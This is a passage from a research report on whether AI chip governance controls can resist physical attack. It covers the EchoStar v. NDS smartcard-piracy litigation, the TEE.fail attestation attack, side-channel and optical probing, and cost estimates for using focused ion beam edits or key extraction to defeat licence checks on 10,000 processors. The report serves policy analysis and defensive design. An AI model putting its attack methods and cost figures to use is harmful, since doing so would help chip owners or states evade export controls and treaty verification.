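EchoStar sued NDS in June 2003, alleging that NDS had used hackers to make and distribute counterfeit NagraStar cards and was behind a December 2000 internet posting that explained how to break the genuine card. EchoStar replaced more than 9 million cards at a cost of $94.6 million, or about $10 each.

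EchoStar argued that NDS wanted to keep DirecTV, the largest of its American customers mentioned in the case, from switching to NagraStar's cards. NDS replied that EchoStar's security was poor and that descriptions of its weaknesses had been on the internet since 1998. NDS's lawyer told the jury that "EchoStar just wants someone to pay for their card swap," according to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty*.

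Tarnovsky testified that he had built "the stinger", a device that could communicate with any smartcard. He also admitted receiving $20,000 in cash hidden in electronic devices, according to SC Magazine. He denied the piracy allegations, and the cash did not prove who had posted the instructions.

The court had clearer evidence about a smaller incident. In November 2000, Tarnovsky read online that someone could reprogram DirecTV cards to receive EchoStar's channels. He tried this while his supervisor, John Norris, was present, in what the court called the P1 Test, and briefly received EchoStar's signal without permission.

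After a four-week trial in 2008, the jury distinguished sharply between these events.

| Event | NDS's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two engineers reverse-engineered EchoStar's card | Admitted it, for research | No liability |
| Tarnovsky received EchoStar's signal in the P1 Test | Did not dispute it | Violated federal and California law |
| Someone posted instructions for breaking the card | Denied responsibility | Jury found NDS not responsible |

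The jury also found that NDS had not joined a conspiracy or acted with fraud or malice. It awarded $45.69 in actual damages and $1,500 in statutory damages. EchoStar had asked for about $185 million in damages and lost profits, $823 million of NDS's gains and up to $1 billion in statutory damages.

Both sides claimed victory. NDS called the verdict a "resounding affirmation" of its conduct, while the Kudelski Group stressed that the jury had found violations of anti-piracy law. The trial judge at first awarded legal fees to both sides, but the Ninth Circuit held in *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010) that NDS had won, calling the P1 Test "an incidental event."

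The final judgment in *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2012) awarded EchoStar and NagraStar a total of $1,922.01 and ordered EchoStar to pay $17.9 million of NDS's legal fees. Lawyers for EchoStar and NDS had deposed or questioned about 81 people over several years, but EchoStar did not persuade the jury that NDS was behind the leak. The person who posted the instructions under an alias remained unidentified.

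### What the verdict means for reverse engineering

NDS admitted that its staff had broken a competitor's security chip, but it owed nothing for doing so. The case is a useful but limited example for a company that wants to study an AI chip. EchoStar based all its claims on the leak, so the jury did not have to decide whether the laboratory work alone would have been lawful. The appeals court also marked its decision as not binding on later cases.

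EchoStar lost its two claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. A satellite card controls access to films and programmes, whereas a licence check on an AI chip might control how much computing the chip can do. A chipmaker could argue that the check also protects its copyrighted firmware, but the EchoStar verdict would not settle that question.

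The laws that NDS did break would be even less useful to a chipmaker, because they concern receiving a television signal and possessing equipment to decode it. The owner of a governed AI chip would be altering a processor it owns, without intercepting a broadcast.

The judge also ordered NDS to stop the illegal testing. The *Permanent Injunction*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in October 2008, barred NDS from receiving EchoStar's signal without authorisation anywhere in the United States. Its restrictions on decoding devices applied only in California, and it did not prohibit the laboratory in Haifa from reverse-engineering another card.

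NDS asked for an exception to let it analyse pirate equipment during investigations. The judge refused, though he limited the rules on devices to knowing and wilful conduct. He had found that both sides admitted to tests like Tarnovsky's and called them common in the industry. A laboratory may therefore break the law when it tries out the result of taking a chip apart, even if it was allowed to take the chip apart.

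### Recruitment and its risks

Hiring individual experts was NDS's most productive route. The company hired Kömmerling and Tarnovsky, and said it also offered a job to Boris Floricic, a Berlin hacker who had obtained information about a German television card, but that he turned it down. German police said many companies had tried to recruit Floricic before his death.

NDS also hired people from government. Hazak had been deputy head of Israel's domestic security agency, Norris had worked in US Navy intelligence, and Ray Adams had been a Scotland Yard commander. NDS said it employed its security officers to find pirates and have them arrested, which did not require knowing how to open a chip. These hires show that a private firm could recruit former intelligence staff, but not that it learned a government's technical methods from them.

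An expert can still use the skill after leaving an employer. In 2010, after leaving NDS, Tarnovsky showed how he had broken a security chip of a type used in trusted platform modules, according to Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010). The attack required a focused ion beam (FIB) and took him six months, and he still had unanswered questions about the chip. This is strong evidence that one experienced person with access to a FIB could attack a well-protected chip, but weaker evidence about AI processors, where finding the right circuit could take a team much longer.

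Recruits can also give evidence against the company that hired them, as Kömmerling did after teaching NDS's engineers. In May 2002, someone broke into an NDS employee's car and stole a hard drive with thousands of company documents and emails. EchoStar said the emails proved its case, while NDS suggested they might be fabricated and tried to keep them out of court.

A company attacking its own AI chips would face the same risk, because the people directing the attack would have to know which control they were trying to defeat, and any of them could later tell the chipmaker or a government.

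### Contracts, false purposes, purchases and compulsion

A customer can gain a lasting ability to attack chips through an open contract if the contractor trains the customer's staff. According to Kömmerling, NDS's engineers used his method on the Canal+ card themselves. A customer with that ability would not have to return to the contractor for each new target or tell him what the targets were.

An established laboratory is harder to hire because it could lose its chipmaker customers and, if it evaluates chips in Europe, perhaps its authorisation to do so. An in-house laboratory like NDS's avoids both problems because it does not need outside customers or a licence to evaluate chips.

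The NDS judgments do not describe anyone placing an order with an outside laboratory under a false purpose. But Tarnovsky testified that HarperCollins, a book publisher that News Corporation also owned, paid him regularly for ten years. Someone who saw only those payments would not have guessed that he worked on smartcards, and a laboratory that checks only the name of the company paying the bill could be similarly misled about a customer. A false purpose would work best for a task that looks harmless. It would work less well for a circuit edit, because the operator would expect the designer's layout file.

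Buying a company could give the buyer its equipment, staff and customer files all at once. In 2008 News Corporation and funds advised by the private equity firm Permira proposed to buy out NDS's other shareholders at $63 a share. NDS's earnings figures imply about 58 million shares, so that price valued the whole company at roughly $3.7 billion. The deal needed approval from the other shareholders, England's High Court and some regulators.

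Few buyers would pay that much just for a group of chip attackers. Most of NDS's value lay in its television business, which had revenue of $850 million that year. A specialist laboratory would be a more sensible target, and such firms are sometimes sold, as Riscure was to Keysight. Even then, the experts the buyer wanted could resign.

These cases provide the least evidence for compulsion. Hazak's former job connected NDS's management to Israeli intelligence, but neither the judgments nor the accusations against NDS mention an Israeli government order to attack a card. Laws can make compulsion possible, as in China, where there are legal duties to assist intelligence work, but a government would still need to find someone with the right skill. An unwilling expert might also do poor work, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether an attack failed because the chip was strong or because the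 attacker stopped trying.

### Who would feel these limits

Courts have most influence over private firms that do business in their jurisdiction. NDS was a British company with a laboratory in Israel, but it had an office in California and sold cards to an American broadcaster. EchoStar could therefore sue it in the United States and question its Israeli engineers. The same lawsuit would be much less threatening to a laboratory with no American customers, staff or property.

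Even when a firm is within legal reach, the party that sues it may bear most of the expense. The two parties asked the court for a combined $39.9 million in legal fees, and the plaintiff paid most of the defendant's. A chipmaker would probably want strong evidence before accusing a large customer of breaking the controls.

Licensing rules would do little to restrain a laboratory's own government. The national authority that could withdraw a European laboratory's authorisation is part of that government and could choose not to act. A friendly foreign government might avoid asking the laboratory for help because relations could suffer if the project became public. A rival government would have less to lose diplomatically but would find it harder to approach the laboratory openly, so it would have more reason to recruit a former employee or work through an intermediary.

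Unlike a government, a private company cannot excuse a laboratory from the law, but it can offer to pay one, or build its own if others refuse. NDS built its own when piracy threatened its business. A company with billions of dollars of restricted processors might have an even stronger financial reason to do so, especially if its own government supported or ignored the work.

### How the secret came out

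In late 1998, about a year after the reported success in Haifa, DirecTV told NagraStar at a meeting about supplying cards that someone had broken NagraStar's card. NagraStar had apparently not detected the attack on its own.

Other evidence came out because pirates sold cards, posted instructions and moved cash. In 2000, police in Texas found suspicious packages containing CD and DVD players with more than $40,000 hidden inside. The lawsuits then produced affidavits, internal documents and testimony from NDS's engineers.

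A company that broke the controls on its own AI chips would leave fewer clues, because it would not need to sell the method or post it online and could keep the modified chips in its own data centre. There could therefore be many more secret commissions than the handful of known cases, though the lack of records does not show that there are.

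## What attacks and cost estimates exist for AI chips

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that let a server pass Nvidia's security checks while its AI processor ran without protection. They did not open any chips, so the attack is weak evidence about invasive laboratories, but it is much better evidence that an owner may be able to defeat a control on data-centre hardware without hiring such a laboratory.

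### TEE.fail

Intel and AMD build trusted execution environments into their server processors. These environments encrypt the memory that a customer's program uses, so that even the server's operator should be unable to read it, and they sign attestations. Nvidia's version, Confidential Computing, depends partly on the server's main processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100 produces an attestation report, which the protected environment on the main processor then verifies.

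*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the main processor's memory. The targeted servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data can produce the same encrypted output each time. The researchers put a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, recorded the traffic and matched repeated patterns to known values. As in EUCLEAK, they were looking for the secret number used to create a digital signature. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation, on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.

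The team could use that key to sign false reports for any Intel processor of that kind. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran two applications without protection while the checks still succeeded.

The equipment cost less than $1,000, mostly because the team bought outdated instruments second-hand. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. This gap is a reason for caution about any estimate of what an attack on an AI chip would cost, since a published figure may only be what the first team happened to spend.

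Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must also take control of the server's operating system. This requirement would stop many thieves but not the server's owner. He says the attack takes three minutes, which presumably excludes the time needed to build the device and write the software.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the attack because its protection does not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards but not its software. However, it leaves governed AI chips unprotected from such attacks by their owners.

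Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct the encryption on existing processors with an update. They say some users have begun to check that a server is in a trusted data centre or to accept only processors on an approved list. The first remedy would be circular for location reporting, because the owner may be lying about where the server is.

TEE.fail did not extract a key from an Nvidia processor or test Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool or a licence check. A stolen Intel key would not be enough to forge location reports if the AI processor signed them itself and a remote server tied each one to that processor. If the designer instead let the main processor vouch for the AI processor, the owner could attack the main processor, which would be much cheaper.

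### Side channels and optical probing

Researchers have also attacked smaller devices that run AI models. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held an electromagnetic probe under a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a language model with about a billion parameters. They made 120,750 recordings of the model producing 50 sensitive words and trained their software on about 84,500 of them. In 97.2 per cent of cases, the software then identified which of the 50 words the model was producing. For words outside the training set, it ranked the right word among the top 100 candidates, out of about 128,000, in 67 per cent of cases.

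The attack was easier because the attackers fixed the processor's speed and the device signalled when to start recording. The target was an ordinary processor, not an AI accelerator. Alhalawani and colleagues cite earlier work on hardware closer to AI accelerators, in which other researchers used electromagnetic measurements to recover neural-network weights from an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small board for robots and cameras, and from Tensor Cores, Nvidia's specialised arithmetic units.

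These attacks extract data that the owner of a governed chip would normally already have. But a similar probe might pick up a signing key if the designers had not protected the signing circuit. A smartcard laboratory would know how to make that measurement and would not have to open the package.

Optical probing is also spreading from fault-finding to security work. *FEAL* (2026), a talk at a failure-analysis conference in October, proposed using laser voltage probing to watch a chip execute its firmware and reconstruct what the firmware does. Existing methods of extracting firmware can destroy the chip or fail because the firmware is encrypted. The proposed technique is for chips in general, but it could help someone study how an AI processor checks a licence.

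None of these experiments involved opening a data-centre accelerator. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, wrote that most if not all physical attacks on language-model systems had targeted ordinary processors. They considered attacks on accelerators built from several dies equally realistic. Their review covers physical attacks only briefly, so it is modest evidence that the public literature contains no invasive attack on a chip like Nvidia's Blackwell. Teardown firms have opened such chips to measure them, not to attack them.

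### Whom the designers expect to face

Without experiments on the chips, people who design controls have to assume what an attacker can do, and their assumptions differ widely.

| Source | Attackers considered | What the defence should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| O'Gara and colleagues | Those who spend little and fear discovery; those who spend heavily but in secret; those who spend heavily and do not care who knows | Depends on the setting |
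| Petrie | A secret private project with $1 billion; as a harder case, a state acting openly | Stop anyone unlocking 10,000 or more chips |
| Ansari | Companies; well-funded private groups; states | Make cheating cost more than compliance for private attackers, and leave evidence if a state cheats |

O'Gara and colleagues took their categories from work by Onni Aarne and others. The categories depend on motive as much as on skill, which is useful because a company with an excellent laboratory may still avoid an attack if being caught would mean losing its supplier.

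Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers private attackers far more capable than Ansari does. Ansari expects companies to rely mainly on software attacks, such as modifying firmware or exploiting a mistake in the licence check. He thinks well-funded private groups can also use power analysis and voltage faults, but that only states have the failure-analysis laboratories needed to edit circuits with a focused ion beam (FIB).

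The market for laboratory services does not support that last distinction. EAG Laboratories has sold circuit edits on 7 nm chips, IOActive employs its own FIB specialists, and SemiAnalysis built a laboratory for leading-edge chips without outside investors. A company might hesitate to commission an attack, but an attacker would not have to be a state to afford the instruments. Petrie's billion-dollar project better indicates what a determined private attacker could buy.

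### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

The designers also disagree about how good the physical protection has to be. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector detect an attack quickly and cheaply afterward, but does not prevent it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) aims for the first kind. It proposes FlexHEG, a design in which a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" that checks what the chip does. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the system erases the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs reports. It could also blow many tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Putting the memory inside the enclosure would protect it from a device like the one in TEE.fail, but the memory of the server's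 main processor would still be exposed if it stayed outside.

The enclosure is difficult to engineer because AI chips draw hundreds of watts, and it has to let that heat out while keeping probes out. False alarms are another problem. If each enclosure had one false alarm in a thousand years, a data centre with 100,000 of them would have about 100 a year, and each could destroy a working processor if the fuses blew. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofitting existing accelerators as well as changing new ones. Ansari quotes FlexHEG's designers as admitting that early versions "may need to compromise on security".

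Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware is enough. He bases this on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of detecting it. A country that signed an AI treaty and then modified its chips would risk leaving marks that an inspector could find.

Random sampling strengthens this approach. If a country had altered 10 per cent of its chips, an inspector who took apart 50 at random would have a 99.5 per cent chance of examining at least one altered chip. If it had altered only 1 per cent, the chance would be about 39 per cent. The inspector would also have to recognise the alteration, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that small changes are harder to find in more complex chips.

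But tamper evidence is useless if nobody inspects the chips. Smugglers will not allow inspections, and a state that has openly left a treaty will not care whether its chips show signs of tampering. A software attack developed from a few laboratory samples might also leave no physical trace on the rest of the fleet. Ansari's standard therefore suits treaties with inspection rights, while export controls on smuggled chips need protection that works without the owner's cooperation.

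### The price of one circuit edit

Ansari also claims that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". This is the claim in the debate that matters most for invasive laboratories, and it can be tested with a rough calculation.

An employee of TamperSec, which sells protective enclosures, informally estimated that one circuit edit would probably cost less than $1,000. He assumed that a university would rent out a FIB for $100 to $350 an hour, that an edit would take less than an hour, and that preparing a single chip would take about a day. He said he was supervising a project to produce more accurate figures, so he evidently considered these provisional. TamperSec would also benefit if customers thought unprotected chips were easy to attack.

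His total looks low even on his own assumptions. The University of Washington charges $165 an hour for staff, so an eight-hour day of preparation would cost $1,320, not counting time on the ion beam. To keep the total under $1,000, including an hour on the university's machine with an operator, preparation would have to take less than four hours per chip. That may be possible if chips are prepared in batches, since his estimate of a day was for a single chip prepared alone.

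The preparation time is less well supported than the rental price. It comes from IOActive's work on the RP2350, which destroyed the chip. An AI processor is far larger and has to keep working afterwards, possibly for years at high temperature.

The estimate also describes the H100 as a 3 nm chip, but TSMC makes it on a process from its 5 nm generation. The mistake does not undermine his conclusion, since slightly larger features would make the H100 a little easier to edit, but it suggests that he had not worked out the details of an attack on that chip.

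Petrie doubts that the most common FIBs, which use gallium ions, could make the edit at all. He argues that chips made below 7 nm have features too small for these machines to resolve. In the TamperSec estimate, gallium's limit is about 7 nm, while machines using helium ions can work at 1 to 2 nm, at three to five times the cost.

EAG's experience suggests that neither figure is conclusive. Its operators edited 7 nm chips by looking for places with enough clearance, and a beam that cannot resolve a single transistor may still cut a wire that leads to it. Petrie's better defence is to put the security transistors right next to circuits the chip needs to work, so that the operator would have no safe place to cut.

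### Ten thousand chips with one edit each

Suppose a single edit would disable a processor's licence check, and the attacker already knows where to make it. The owner wants to unlock 10,000 processors, Petrie's threshold for a serious breach. The table uses an assumed price of $30,000 per processor and assumes 220 working days a year.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FIB time | 10,000 hours | $1 million to $3.5 million |
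| Preparation | 10,000 days, or about 45 person-years | About $13 million at the Washington staff rate |
| Ruined processors | 1,000, if one in ten fails | $30 million |
| Total | | $44 million to $47 million |

That is about 15 per cent of the processors' purchase price, or roughly $5,000 for each one that survives. The total is less than a twentieth of the budget of Petrie's secret project. If the licence check made the processors worthless to their owner, the work would pay for itself several times over. Ansari's claim is therefore wrong for this design, unless the edit is far slower or riskier than the estimate assumes.

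The result depends more on the failure rate than on the price of the FIB. If the attacker had to use a helium machine at five times the highest rate, the tool time would cost $17.5 million, still less than the value of the ruined processors. If half the processors failed instead of a tenth, the owner would lose $150 million worth of processors and spend about $33,000 for each one that survived, more than the price of a new one.

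Time would be a smaller obstacle. Ten machines running day and night could do 10,000 hours of work in six weeks, but the preparation would take 45 technicians a year. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators last about three years, so the last ones in the queue would have lost about a third of their working life.

These figures leave out the cost of finding the right wire, practising the edit, and getting past any sensor that would erase the chip's keys. Those costs might run to tens of millions of dollars on a well-defended processor, but the attacker would pay them only once for each design.

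### One key for every chip

The attack would be much cheaper if all the processors shared a signing key. Suppose that ten specialists worked for a year at $300,000 each, ruined 50 processors and used a FIB for 1,000 hours at $350 an hour. The total would be about $4.9 million, which is $490 per processor for 10,000 processors, or $49 per processor for 100,000.

Revoking a shared key would also cause problems for the manufacturer. Once it stopped accepting reports signed with that key, honest owners would lose attestation too, until the manufacturer gave their processors a new key.

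If each chip had its own signing key, the owner would have to extract every key without destroying the chip. The cost would then be closer to that of the single edit, and could be higher, because reading a protected value from a working chip may take more than one cut.

An owner might attack the circuit board instead of the processor. The TamperSec estimate's author pointed out that the H100's board has a separate security chip that authenticates stored firmware, and that an attacker might replace it with a counterfeit. Once somebody had designed the counterfeit, installing it would be a soldering job. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres, so people have already modified boards on an industrial scale. Designers can respond with component pairing, in which the parts check one another's identity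 and do not work with a part they don't recognise.

### Ten thousand locks on each chip

Petrie's design is meant to remove the single point of attack. It would place up to 10,000 small "security blocks" across each processor, each responsible for an essential function, such as part of the processor's arithmetic or the routing of data.

Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is turned on. The block then generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and counts down as the chip works. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless. The block holds only the authority's public key, so it contains no secret to steal. The owner cannot reuse an old licence because the random number changes each time.

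Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari thinks a block would need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against power analysis and induced faults, but if that protection tripled the size of each block, the total would still be only 1.5 per cent. The extra power and design work are harder to estimate.

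Editing all 10,000 blocks on one processor would take as much FIB time as editing the entire fleet in the earlier example. The tool time would cost $1 million to $3.5 million per processor, or $10 billion to $35 billion for 10,000 processors. Petrie says in one place that an attacker would have to defeat every block and in another that a majority would be enough, but the attack would be impractical even at half the cost.

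Automation might help more. If a machine could make each edit in one minute, the 10,000 edits to a processor would take about a week and cost between $17,000 and $58,000 in tool time. But for nine out of ten processors to survive, no more than about one edit in 95,000 could ruin the processor. Ansari's claim that FIB attacks do not scale is right for this design.

The blocks would still share some weaknesses. A logic error copied into all of them could let one attack defeat the whole set, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs. An attacker who stole the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences without touching a chip. To address this, Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each use of the key and giving different batches of chips different keys.

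The design is also only a proposal. Ansari found no working prototype of such a mechanism in the literature, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. Processors already in data centres would not have the mechanism.

### Which laboratories could attempt each attack

| Control | Likely method | Laboratories that could attempt it |
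|---|---|---|
| Attestation that trusts the server's main processor | Memory-bus device | University groups, security consultancies and skilled hobbyists |
| Separate security chip on the board | Replacement or key extraction | Consultancies and smartcard evaluators, then an assembly workshop |
| One key shared by all processors | Invasive study of a few samples | A smartcard evaluator or consultancy working with an advanced failure-analysis laboratory |
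| One licence check per processor | One edit on every chip | A large contract laboratory, or one built by a state or wealthy company |
| Thousands of checks per processor | A flaw in the design, or a stolen licensing key | No laboratory could do it by editing |

The third and fourth cases call for different kinds of organisation. Extracting a shared key is a research project for a small team with rare skills. It involves few chips, so it would attract little attention, and an outside laboratory doing the work might not learn its purpose. University groups also have the skills, but the smallest process node at which they have published a key extraction is 20 nm.

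Editing 10,000 processors is closer to manufacturing than to laboratory work. EAG has edited batches of hundreds of chips for their designers, but an order dozens of times larger from someone who did not design the chip would be hard to explain. MA-tek and its competitors also depend on the chip companies whose controls the customer would be trying to defeat. A state or wealthy company would probably use an outside laboratory only to develop the edit, if at all, and then buy machines and train technicians to repeat it.

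More focused ion beam (FIB) machines would not help an attacker against thousands of checks. Ansari regards supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging would be in every chip in a production run. Adding one would require access to the chipmaker or its suppliers, which a laboratory that carries out invasive attacks cannot provide.
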